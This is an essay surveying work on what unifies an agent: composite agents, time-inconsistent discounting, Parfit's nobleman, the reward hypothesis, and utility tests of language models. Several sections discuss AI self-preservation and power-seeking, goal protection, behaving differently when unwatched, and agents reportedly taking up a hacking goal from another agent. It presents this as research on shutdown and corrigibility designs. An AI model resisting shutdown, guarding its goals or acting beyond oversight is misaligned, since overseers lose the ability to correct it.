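In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026; first appeared 2025) ask when every part of a composite agent is better off belonging to it. They model each part as a probability distribution over outcomes and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The composite has its own distribution, and a part gains if its expected utility is higher under that distribution than under the part's original one.

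Suppose one part of Nadia assigns 90 per cent to an evening of music, 8 per cent to research and 2 per cent to a visit to her father, and another part assigns them 90, 2 and 8. Lee and colleagues combine parts by logarithmic pooling. With equal weights, this means multiplying the two probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent. Music rises to 91.8 per cent, and research and the visit get 4.1 per cent each. Each part's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the composite moves towards the outcome they both favour. If Nadia averaged the probabilities instead, she would get 90, 5 and 5, and each part's expected utility would fall to −0.417.

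They prove that averaging can never make one part better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every part, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two, any gain for one part is a loss for another. For some combinations of parts, no set of positive weights benefits all of them. A part can also gain from joining while one of its own subparts loses. Any agent in the model can be divided into any number of distinct parts, so finding a division does not show that the agent is really made of those parts.

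The model treats what a part expects as what it wants. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption for language models, which developers train to assign high probability to text, but it fits people less well. Nadia, for example, may be almost certain her father will need an operation without wanting him to have one.

Lee and colleagues also use their mathematical model to explain the Waluigi effect in language models, where training a model to be helpful can make hostile behaviour easier to bring out. They prove that if the composite can change only slightly, a large enough increase in the weight of a benevolent component must also increase the weight of components that pull the other way, as long as the remaining components do not lose weight. The result is about components of the mathematical model, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found corresponding structures in a trained network.

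In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as an agent, whether or not its parts benefit, if treating it as one rational chooser correctly predicts what it does, including after an intervention changes its circumstances. Because any behaviour fits some utility function, they count an agent as non-trivial only if it changes its behaviour in at least some circumstances.

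Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, a standard design in machine learning. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither aims at reward itself, but if the rewards change, the critic's predictions change and the actor's choices follow. They prove that, for a single decision, the pair is accurately described as one agent that maximises reward. Reward is not a weighted sum of what the actor and the critic each maximise, so a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has.

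They also prove that parts that never adapt to their circumstances cannot form a non-trivial agent, provided the descriptions of the parts and the whole correspond in certain ways. For example, if the twenty clerks stuck to their one price list whatever happened to costs and customers, their office would not count as an agent unless somebody revised the list.

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed how much the citizens valued polluting, and tested whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single maximiser. This method reduced the error, compared with assuming no change, by 95.0 per cent when voters paid for the costs their votes imposed on others and by 88.6 per cent when each country adopted the median vote. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen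 decide, the method's predictions were 9.3 per cent worse than assuming no change.

The 95 per cent figure is not surprising, because that voting rule selects the pollution level with the greatest total utility for the citizens, so each country does maximise a sum. The median vote does not add up utilities, yet it also made the countries fairly predictable as single agents. Under both rules, the citizens still disagreed about how much pollution there should be, and some got a level they had voted against.

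## Does one objective hold an agent together over time?

The parts of a person that disagree may be the same person on different days. Suppose Nadia does whatever promises the most satisfaction each day, as she weighs it that day. Her choices on any one day fit a single ranking, but Friday's ranking may conflict with Sunday's, even if she has learned nothing new and wants the same things. This can happen because she cares less about satisfaction the further off it is.

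### The plan to practise

On Sunday, Nadia's friends invite her out for the coming Friday. If she goes, she gets 50 units of satisfaction that evening. If she stays in and practises, she gets no satisfaction on Friday, but she gets 100 units the following Monday from playing well in a concert.

Discounting means giving satisfaction less weight because it lies in the future. In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, an amount A that is D days away has a present value of V = A/(1 + D).

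| Day | Going out (50 on Friday) | Practising (100 on Monday) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 50/6 = 8.3 | 100/9 = 11.1 |
| Wednesday | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| Friday | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

On Sunday she plans to practise. By Wednesday she is indifferent between practising and going out, and on Friday she goes out. On both Sunday and Friday she chooses the option with the higher value at the time, but her choice on Friday undoes the one she made on Sunday.

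Under exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies the value by the same fraction. If the fraction is 0.8, going out is worth 50 × 0.8⁵ = 16.4 on Sunday and practising is worth 100 × 0.8⁸ = 16.8. On Friday, going out is worth 50 and practising is worth 100 × 0.8³ = 51.2. The concert always comes three days after the evening out, so the ratio between the two values stays the same and Nadia never changes her mind.

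Exponential discounting keeps her preferences consistent over time, but it does not make her patient. If the fraction were 0.7, practising would be worth only 34.3 on Friday, so she would have preferred going out all along and would miss out on the concert.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz imagines someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and keeps reconsidering her plan. If she weights future dates by how far away they are, she will always confirm her earlier plan only if she discounts exponentially. The relative weight of two dates must stay the same as both approach, so each extra day of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor, k. If the present has a weight of 1, a date D days away has a weight of k^D. She can still give extra weight to champagne on her birthday, because this weight is tied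 to the calendar date and does not change as the date gets closer.

Strotz thought that most people start out overvaluing the near future and learn to plan consistently from their parents and from social pressure. In the 1970s the psychiatrist George Ainslie argued, largely from experiments on animals, that discounting is roughly hyperbolic, and used this to explain impulsive behaviour. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. As the delays to both rewards became shorter, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller one.

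Some subjects may have doubted that they would ever receive the later reward, but a constant daily risk of losing it would not explain the reversal, because it would produce exponential discounting. A more serious limitation is that the experiment tested only how preferences vary with delay. It does not show that someone who makes a plan on Sunday will abandon it by Friday, since her tastes or circumstances may also change during the week.

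### Dealing with Friday in advance

If Nadia does discount hyperbolically, she is vulnerable to a money pump that works only because time passes. On Sunday she would give up to 2.8 units of present satisfaction to exchange the evening out for the practice. On Friday she would give up to 25 units to exchange them back. She could end up going out as originally arranged, having given up satisfaction both times, even though her preferences on each day met all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

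Strotz describes two ways of coping. One is precommitment, in which a person removes a future option or attaches a penalty to it, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Nadia could arrange on Sunday to lose something on Friday if she goes out. What she stands to lose would have to be worth more than 25 to her by then, but she would not expect to lose it. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments a year instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest.

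The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that one will actually follow. Nadia would predict that she will go out on Friday, so she would not book a teacher for that evening. This prevents her from abandoning her plans, but only because she no longer makes the plan she would most like to carry out.

Ainslie suggests a third way, which is to treat today's choice as a precedent. Suppose Nadia faces a choice like this one every four days, and believes that what she does this Friday will settle the next twenty choices as well. With hyperbolic discounting, practising all 21 times is worth 91.1 to her on Friday, and going out all 21 times is worth 90.8. She can therefore stick to a rule of practising without any outside penalty. But if she comes to believe that she can make an exception this once and keep the rule afterwards, going out is again worth more.

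### Desires she does not have yet

In the concert example, Nadia wants the same two things all week, but her desires may also change. Suppose that in March she has no interest in the research post but expects to want it badly by September, and she would have to apply in March. Does she have a reason to apply?

Sidgwick thought that one objective does hold an agent together over time, since he held that a rational person cares equally about all parts of her life. Thomas Nagel tried to explain this equal concern in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) by arguing that reasons are timeless. If someone will have a reason to speak Italian when she visits Italy next year, she has a reason to learn it now, whether or not she wants to. On his view, a person who denied this would be treating her future self as less real than her present one.

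The opposing view is that only present desires give reasons. In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) sets out the consequences of this view that Nagel found absurd. Nadia might have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want, or a reason to do something now that she will later have a reason to undo. In one of Nagel's examples, a person briefly wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow. Nagel thinks acting on this desire would clearly be irrational.

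A theory that bases reasons on present desires has to include present desires about the future, because it needs them to explain prudence. On this view, people save for old age because they now want to be comfortable then. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* argues that such a theory can account both for prudence and for acting on other present desires about the future. *Prudence and Perdurance* treats a person as a series of temporal parts and argues that the present part has reasons to look after later ones because they can help it get what it wants. For example, a composer needs her later self to finish her symphony. On this account, she has less reason to look after a later self who will want to burn it.

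MacIntosh replies that a rational person's present and future desires cannot conflict in the way Nagel's objection requires. Anyone who wants something usually has a reason to keep wanting it, because she is more likely to bring it about if she does. She should give up the desire only when it is more likely to be satisfied that way, as when a man who wants to attract women finds that wanting this puts them off. Her later desires would therefore normally develop from her earlier ones in ways that serve the earlier ones. This reply covers changes that a person makes for reasons. But people also change through age, illness, parenthood and new friends, without first checking whether the change serves their present desires.

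### Parfit's challenge

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that the rational egoist is in an unstable position between Nagel's view and the view that only present desires count. The egoist lets Nadia ignore other people's desires, but not the desires she will have in September and does not have now. Parfit thinks a theory should treat "I" and "now" alike. If Nadia may ask why she should give up her own satisfaction for someone else's, she may also ask why she should give up what she wants now for what she will want later. Nagel's answer does not help the egoist, because in the book where he gives it he also argues that reasons must be impersonal as well as timeless. If that is right, Nadia has as much reason to serve other people's desires as her own.

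The egoist may reply that a reason keeps its force over time, so what Nadia will have reason to want in September already counts in March. Parfit tests this against past desires. From age seven to twenty-four, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he should later lose the desire. He did lose it, although he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. Few people would think that he still had a strong reason to write poems. But if a desire can lose its force because it is past, the egoist has to explain why a future desire should already have full force.

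One possible explanation is that frustrating a future desire will make someone unhappy, while frustrating a desire she has lost usually will not. That is a good reason for Nadia to care about September. But this explanation depends on how satisfied she will feel, and the egoist was supposed to count whether her desires are in fact satisfied.

Parfit develops the point with an example from Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Egoism requires him to give his future values the same weight as his present ones, after allowing for the chance that his prediction is wrong. That may be sensible if the values are only tastes, like a liking for cold showers. But Parfit holds that equal weighting would be irrational if the man thinks his present values are justified and his later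 ones contemptible.

Parfit does not conclude that people are free to neglect their futures. He imagines a man who cares about his pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on a Wednesday, and Parfit thinks he is irrational. Parfit allows that reason may require everyone to care equally about all parts of their own lives, but denies that this concern must outweigh every other.

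### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known example of conflict between earlier and later selves first appeared in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

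In middle age the husband asks his wife to revoke the document. She may feel that she still owes her promise to the young man she married, and that her husband cannot release her from it. Parfit thinks this makes sense because he takes a person's survival to consist in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. Just as we divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union, the wife may find it more accurate to divide her husband's life between two successive selves.

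Korsgaard's first reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time, whether or not Parfit is right about personal identity. A person has only one body to act with, and most of what she does makes sense only as part of a longer activity. For example, she cannot spend a year caring for her father unless she counts on herself to still be there months later.

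In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard applies this idea to the nobleman. He treats his future reasons as "tools and obstacles" rather than as reasons, so he is at war with himself. Like Korsgaard's two rivals who are ready to shoot each other, he regards reasons as private to each self. Korsgaard thinks a unified person's reasons must have force for both their earlier and later selves.

Garnett replies that even an ideally just person might have to plot against her future self. If she had good evidence that she would later suffer a moral collapse, she might have a duty to limit the damage by putting her money or weapons out of reach. Korsgaard can point out that this person expects to become irrational, whereas the nobleman expects only to have different values. But Garnett describes a nobleman who gives away his land because he believes that every nobleman owes his estate to his own serfs. That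 reason is private in Korsgaard's sense, since it concerns only his own serfs, yet it commits him to thinking his older self will be wrong to keep the land.

Garnett's reply seems right about what principles can do. Adopting a principle at twenty-five doesn't guarantee that a person will still hold it at fifty, and the same is true of a resolution to maximise. If the nobleman maximises according to the values he holds at each age, he signs the document when young and tries to revoke it when older. MacIntosh's argument even gives the young man a reason to protect his ideals from change if he can.

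### A utility function over a whole life

The maximiser can try to prevent these conflicts by ranking whole lives instead of ranking options afresh each day. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) applies prudence to whole lives first and to single acts only derivatively. Prudence depends on the person's own conception of the good, so a life spent pursuing riches may be prudent even if other people think it a bad one.

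Suppose Nadia has a single utility function over whole lives, in which Friday's evening out adds 50 and Monday's concert adds 100, whichever day she considers them. On Sunday she plans to practise on Friday, and when Friday comes she still prefers to practise. As long as she keeps the same function and the facts turn out as she expected, the rest of her best plan remains best as she carries it out, because any better way to continue from Friday would already have been part of a better plan on Sunday. This gives her more unity than maximising day by day, without the need for penalties.

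But the argument assumes that the agent keeps the function, and it leaves open whose desires go into it. If the young nobleman ranks whole lives by his socialist ideals, binding his older self scores highly, but the function then represents only one side's aims in the conflict. If he counts all the desires he will ever have, he may get the opposite answer. Suppose his wish to give the land away has a strength of 8 and lasts ten years, and his later wish to keep it has a strength of 4 and lasts thirty. Multiplying strength by duration gives 80 for giving the land away and 120 for keeping it. He would then have to help his older self keep land that he believes should go to the peasants.

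Parfit doubts that duration should always count in this way, and if it didn't count here, the ideals would win by 8 to 4. Strotz saw that such choices are like weighing one person's utility against another's, and wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family of brothers. Each year the eldest divides the income from an estate and then dies, leaving the next brother in charge. The eldest can draw up a schedule for all the years to come, but unless he makes it irrevocable, it will last only if his brothers accept it. Nadia can likewise draw up a ranking in March that gives September's desires their full weight, but in September she will still have to decide whether to follow it.

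## What follows for AI agents designed around one objective?

Nadia can draw up a ranking in March but cannot guarantee that she will follow it in September. An AI designer seems to be in a stronger position, because they can choose one number and train the system to increase it. In reinforcement learning, roughly, the system tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This does not guarantee that the trained system has a single goal, or that a single utility function describes what it does, though people often infer both.

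### Training reward and acquired goals

Suppose a designer rewards a kitchen robot for clearing up messes. During training, the reward alters the robot's internal settings so that it tends to repeat whatever led to a high score. This can work even if the robot doesn't represent the reward or want more of it. The robot might end up wanting clean floors, wanting to wipe anything that looks like a spill, or wanting the inspector to look pleased. If all three lead to the same behaviour in training, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour any of them. The difference may appear only later, for example when the robot encounters a tablecloth with a pattern that looks like coffee stains.

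Levine notes that trained systems often do not adopt the reward function as their own utility function, especially in conditions that differ from training. He cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues. In one, a system learned to play a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system tended to run past it to the end.

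Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals do not generally have reproduction as a goal. They have hunger, thirst, pain and attachment to their young, which work on different timescales, since an animal can put off eating for hours but has to deal with pain at once. The comparison with AI is loose, because evolution shapes animals much less directly than training shapes an AI system, but it does show that selection on one measure can produce an agent with many goals.

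A system's goal may also come from outside its training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes agents built on language models that make and carry out plans for whatever objective a user types in. Such a system can have a different goal every hour without further training. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and that they got this goal from another AI agent, not a human.

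A system with one goal may still make choices that no single utility function fits. A chess program might aim only at winning but judge openings by rough estimates, and so prefer opening A to B, B to C, and C to A. Because these preferences form a cycle, the program's choices are not unified even though it has one goal. Finding a utility function that fits a system's behaviour also does not show that the system has a goal, because some utility function fits any behaviour if whole histories can count as outcomes.

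### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what researchers call the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. The hypothesis concerns which goals a designer can express as a reward and doesn't cover which goals a system acquires from training on it.

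*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the different and bolder claim that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment is enough to produce intelligence. A robot trying to keep a kitchen as clean as possible, for example, would have to recognise utensils, remember where they go, and persuade children to make less mess. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and had great difficulty combining them. AlphaZero received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its abilities came out "innately integrated into a unified whole".

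AlphaZero is good evidence that a single objective can unify how a system acts, because every move serves the same result. But Go has an agreed definition of winning, which a kitchen lacks. AlphaZero also combined several abilities to pursue one goal, whereas Nadia's difficulty is that she has several goals.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that agents with several goals need several rewards. A driverless taxi might have three routes, each scored for speed and safety. The motorway scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the back streets score 0 and 10, and the ring road scores 4 and 4. If the designer adds the two scores, with a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the ring road always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5. No choice of weights will make the taxi take the ring road, though many passengers would prefer it.

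A defender of single rewards can answer that the designer should reward the passenger's overall satisfaction with the journey, which is also one number. That works for one journey but may not when the scores build up over many steps. How much an extra minute's delay matters may then depend on the delay so far, in which case the reward must depend on what has already happened.

Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects and eventually invents technologies and founds a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues find this strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They recommend separate rewards, partly because people could then see which trade-off the system had made and correct it. Somebody still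 has to decide how to trade the rewards off against each other.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

A reward function is Markov if each reward depends only on the agent's current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward function. One example has two situations and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each situation.

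Imagine a robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and can sweep or mop in either. Its designer wants to try out both methods, so the robot should sweep one room and mop the other, and it doesn't matter which is which. Add up the rewards for the two acceptable policies:

(sweep kitchen + mop hall) + (mop kitchen + sweep hall)

The two unacceptable policies contain the same four rewards in a different order:

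(sweep kitchen + sweep hall) + (mop kitchen + mop hall)

The totals are equal, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both of the unacceptable ones. Discounting later rewards does not change this, because it reduces the value of sweeping and of mopping the hall by the same factor.

Tasks with no matching reward function are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small simulated environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tested, some tasks had no matching reward function. The proportion with a match fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient way to check whether a task has a matching reward function and to construct one if it does.

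A simple remedy for the robot's problem is to include a record of what it did in the previous room in its current situation, and reward it for doing something different. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains when this kind of remedy is necessary. If preferences over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a reward can always express them, provided that it may depend on the whole history. The designer sets the reward for each step to the amount that step adds to the history's utility.

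A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. If u is the utility function, t is one step of experience and h is the history that comes after it, the condition amounts to this:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the step's reward, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. Putting the same step in front of two histories can therefore shrink or remove the difference between them, but cannot reverse it. The cleaning task breaks this condition because mopping the hall is better after sweeping the kitchen and worse after mopping the kitchen. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions, and have published a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

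Some sensible goals fail the conditions of Bowling and colleagues' theorem, so it does not establish the reward hypothesis for every goal. They discuss one such kind, goals with a limit attached. For example, a courier robot might have to deliver as many parcels as it can while causing at most one scratch a day on average.

| Plan | Parcels | Scratches |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 1 |
| Reckless | 10 | 2 |
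| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 |

The robot prefers the careful plan because the reckless one breaks the limit. If a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out a plan or stays in the depot, the careful plan gives 2 parcels and half a scratch on average, while the reckless plan gives 5 parcels and one scratch. Both averages are within the limit, so the robot now prefers the coin toss with the reckless plan. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

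A penalty for scratches doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty per scratch is less than the reward for 5 parcels, the reckless plan scores highest, and if it is more, staying in the depot does. If they are equal, the two plans tie, and a toss between them scores the same as either. The toss is the best of these options under the limit, but no penalty makes it score higher than both of its possible results. The courier therefore has one clearly stated goal that no utility function over parcels and scratches represents.

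### The hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly argue about whether real goals meet the conditions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends also studying other objectives, including constraints, logical goals and open-ended goals.

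Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that living things fail two of its conditions, completeness and independence. They say completeness fails because evolution produces organisms that nobody can rank against each other, such as grass and grasshoppers. This seems irrelevant, since a grasshopper might still be able to rank its own options. Their argument about independence is stronger. An animal has to keep its temperature, acidity and risk of death within limits, so it resembles the courier more than a maximiser.

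*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences. The paper also warns against combining goals by combining behaviour. Suppose a rat has learned one route that reaches a large cheese and a small one on the left, and another that reaches the large cheese and a small one on the right. If the rat averages the routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

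The hypothesis remains a working assumption, which *LEMUR* (2026) calls "a key premise in modern RL". The paper observes that the standard way of training language models on human feedback turns people's comparisons of answers into a single reward, which can conflate distinct criteria. It proposes learning a separate reward for each kind of feedback.

### From coherence to power

According to an influential argument, advanced AI systems will be dangerous maximisers whatever their designers intend. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended its first step.

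1. An agent with inconsistent preferences suffers needless losses. Training and competition punish such losses, so highly capable systems will have consistent preferences.
2. An agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.
3. Whatever the function, an agent can usually achieve more of what it values if it stays in operation, keeps its goals unchanged and acquires resources.
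4. So a highly capable system will, by default, resist shutdown and seek power.

Thornley's objections to money pumps apply to the first step, because an agent can avoid losses without complete preferences. Rohin Shah objected in 2018 to the move from the second step to the third. A robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, but it has no use for resources. The third step requires an agent that cares about the state of the world and plans to change it, and an agent can be consistent without doing either.

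Shah's objection seems right, but it is less reassuring than it may sound. Companies want systems that pursue results in the world because such systems can do valuable work. Tarsney expects people to choose to build increasingly agentic systems for this reason. If so, the third step can start from what people build and doesn't need a coherence theorem.

Tarsney is sceptical of the first step and assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent's goals are unknown, meaning that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most. Power is the range of lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If a position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it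 and will take at least a small risk to reach it. Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is a destroyed agent's only option.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent will do in such cases. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice and leave the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to a half and leave the others at one sixth each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, expects 1 from A and 5/6 from B, so it prefers A. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, expects 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B, so it prefers B. We would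 have to know something about an agent's goals to predict which position it will choose.

However, the argument regains much of its force if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any maximiser would find that attractive unless it had to sacrifice a lot to seek it or already expected to do extremely well without it. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like randomly chosen goals, and allows that their designers may give them values that make them averse to seeking power. The result is a reason to find out what a system's goals are before giving it such an opportunity, but it does not predict that the system will take it.

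### Designs that give up the single ranking

Some researchers have tried to make AI systems safer by changing the structure of their preferences. One test is the shutdown problem, which is to design a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley has proved that, under standard assumptions, a system discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and that any system with such a preference will try to cause or prevent the pressing accordingly.

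A designer could try to keep the single objective but make the system uncertain about it. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility while uncertain what that utility is. Suppose a customer-service system assigns a 60 per cent probability to its manager valuing a refund at 10 and a 40 per cent probability to her valuing it at −8. Issuing the refund without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the system asks the manager, and she always judges correctly, she approves only good refunds, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system therefore has a reason to let her overrule it. But if she misjudges 40 per cent of the time, asking is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 8 = 2.32, and the system does better to act alone.

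Some of the manager's apparent mistakes may be choices between options that she can't compare. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that the system must allow for incomplete preferences. A natural way to do this is to represent her by a set of utility functions and ask her whenever they rank the options differently. The main practical objection is that a set wide enough to cover everything a person might care about will give conflicting rankings for most decisions, so the system would ask too often to be much use.

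Thornley's own proposal is to put gaps in the machine's preferences, so that it prefers one outcome to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. A cleaning robot would prefer cleaning four rooms in an hour to cleaning three in an hour, but would have no preference between either of these and cleaning ten rooms in two hours. This is a gap like Nadia's between the post and staying at home, not indifference. Blocking the button normally takes some effort, so the robot would clean fewer rooms however long it ran. Thornley adds a rule against choosing options that are worse for every running time, so the robot would leave the button alone.

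The most serious doubt about this design is whether the gaps in the agent's preferences would last. Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences create an incentive to complete them. However, a system with foresight can avoid losses without doing so. The rule also gives no protection when the agent can block the button without giving anything up.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility that gives obeying a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. With a single numerical score, a system that gets 100 for obeying and expects 150 from finishing its task will disobey, and a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh any finite bonus for obeying. A lexicographic utility ranks options first by whether the system obeys and uses the task only to break ties, much as a dictionary uses the second letter only when the first letters match. The priority has to depend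 on whether the instruction has been given, because a system that always valued being switched off would try to get someone to press the shutdown button.

Lexicographic priority is hard to combine with uncertainty. If any improvement in the chance of obeying outweighs any amount of work, the robot might spend all day checking its off switch and never clean a room. A designer can treat small differences in probability as ties, but must then choose a threshold. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such a priority is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. One likely reason is that a very large finite bonus for obeying will usually fit a finite number of choices just as well. The priority must also cover attempts to influence the instruction, or the robot could obey every order while persuading its owner not to order a shutdown.

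Richard Ngo, who worked with Lee and Kondor on composite agents, has suggested a more radical departure called coalitional agency, in which an advanced agent is a coalition of subagents that keep their own goals and cooperate under procedures that give them reason to take part honestly. A fixed weighted sum of their goals does not encourage honesty, because each subagent can gain by exaggerating what it wants, like Nadia and her sister with their solicitor. Coalitional agency is so far more a direction for theory than a design, and procedures that reward honesty are hard to find. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, any voting rule without a dictator or an element of chance sometimes rewards insincere votes. Lotteries and payments between members can partly solve this problem. Even if its members are honest, a coalition might agree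 on something its human overseers would hate.

### Whether authorship matters for safety

These designs concern what a system chooses and whether it follows through on its choices. None requires the system to be the author of its actions. One can infer, although the researchers do not claim it, that authorship in itself matters little for preventing harm. Daniel and his neighbour buy the same heroin, even though only the neighbour endorses the choice. Likewise, an AI system that took over a power station because one component had overridden the rest would do as much damage as one that had wholeheartedly decided to.

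Unity of choice and unity of execution matter because they make a system better at whatever it is doing, but they don't in themselves make it safe. They prevent waste and broken plans, which is useful when the system's goals are good, but when its goals are bad they also remove mistakes that might have exposed it. Unity over time is more of a problem, because a designer who has made a mistake needs to be able to change the system's goals. Omohundro expected capable agents to protect their goals from change, as the Russian nobleman tried to protect his ideals. The designer therefore has reason to want the system to be less unified over time than the nobleman hoped to be.

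Still, the facts that bear on authorship can help to predict behaviour. Plato's miser behaves well only until he can indulge his other appetites without risk. By analogy, a system whose good conduct depends on one component suppressing the others may behave differently when nobody is watching, or after further training shifts the balance between them. A system whose components all support the same conduct should be more dependable, even if its record so far is the same. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to examine how the system reaches its decisions or test it in situations where the components would favour different actions.

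## Do trained AI models behave as if they had one utility function?

Anyone can offer a language model choices and check whether its answers fit one ranking, even though developers can't infer its goals from the reward used to train it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025) and concluded that large models have coherent values, including some that no developer would have chosen. Other researchers have since found similar patterns in newer models, but they disagree about what the patterns show.

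### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They presented 23 models with two outcomes at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the outcomes in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

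They then fitted a utility to every outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with a variance of σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse 2 and a New York apartment 3, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, so the model should choose the horse over the kayak 84 per cent of the time and the apartment over the kayak 98 per cent of the time. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the fitted utilities also predict choices that nobody has yet offered the model. These predictions were more accurate for larger models.

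The test for transitivity drew outcomes three at a time and calculated how likely the model's preferences were to form a cycle. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. The model's average confidence, used as a stand-in for completeness, was higher in larger models. A model that picks one outcome over another 95 per cent of the time counts as more confident than one that picks it 55 per cent of the time.

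The researchers also asked models about lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, and compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This held even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the result of an election.

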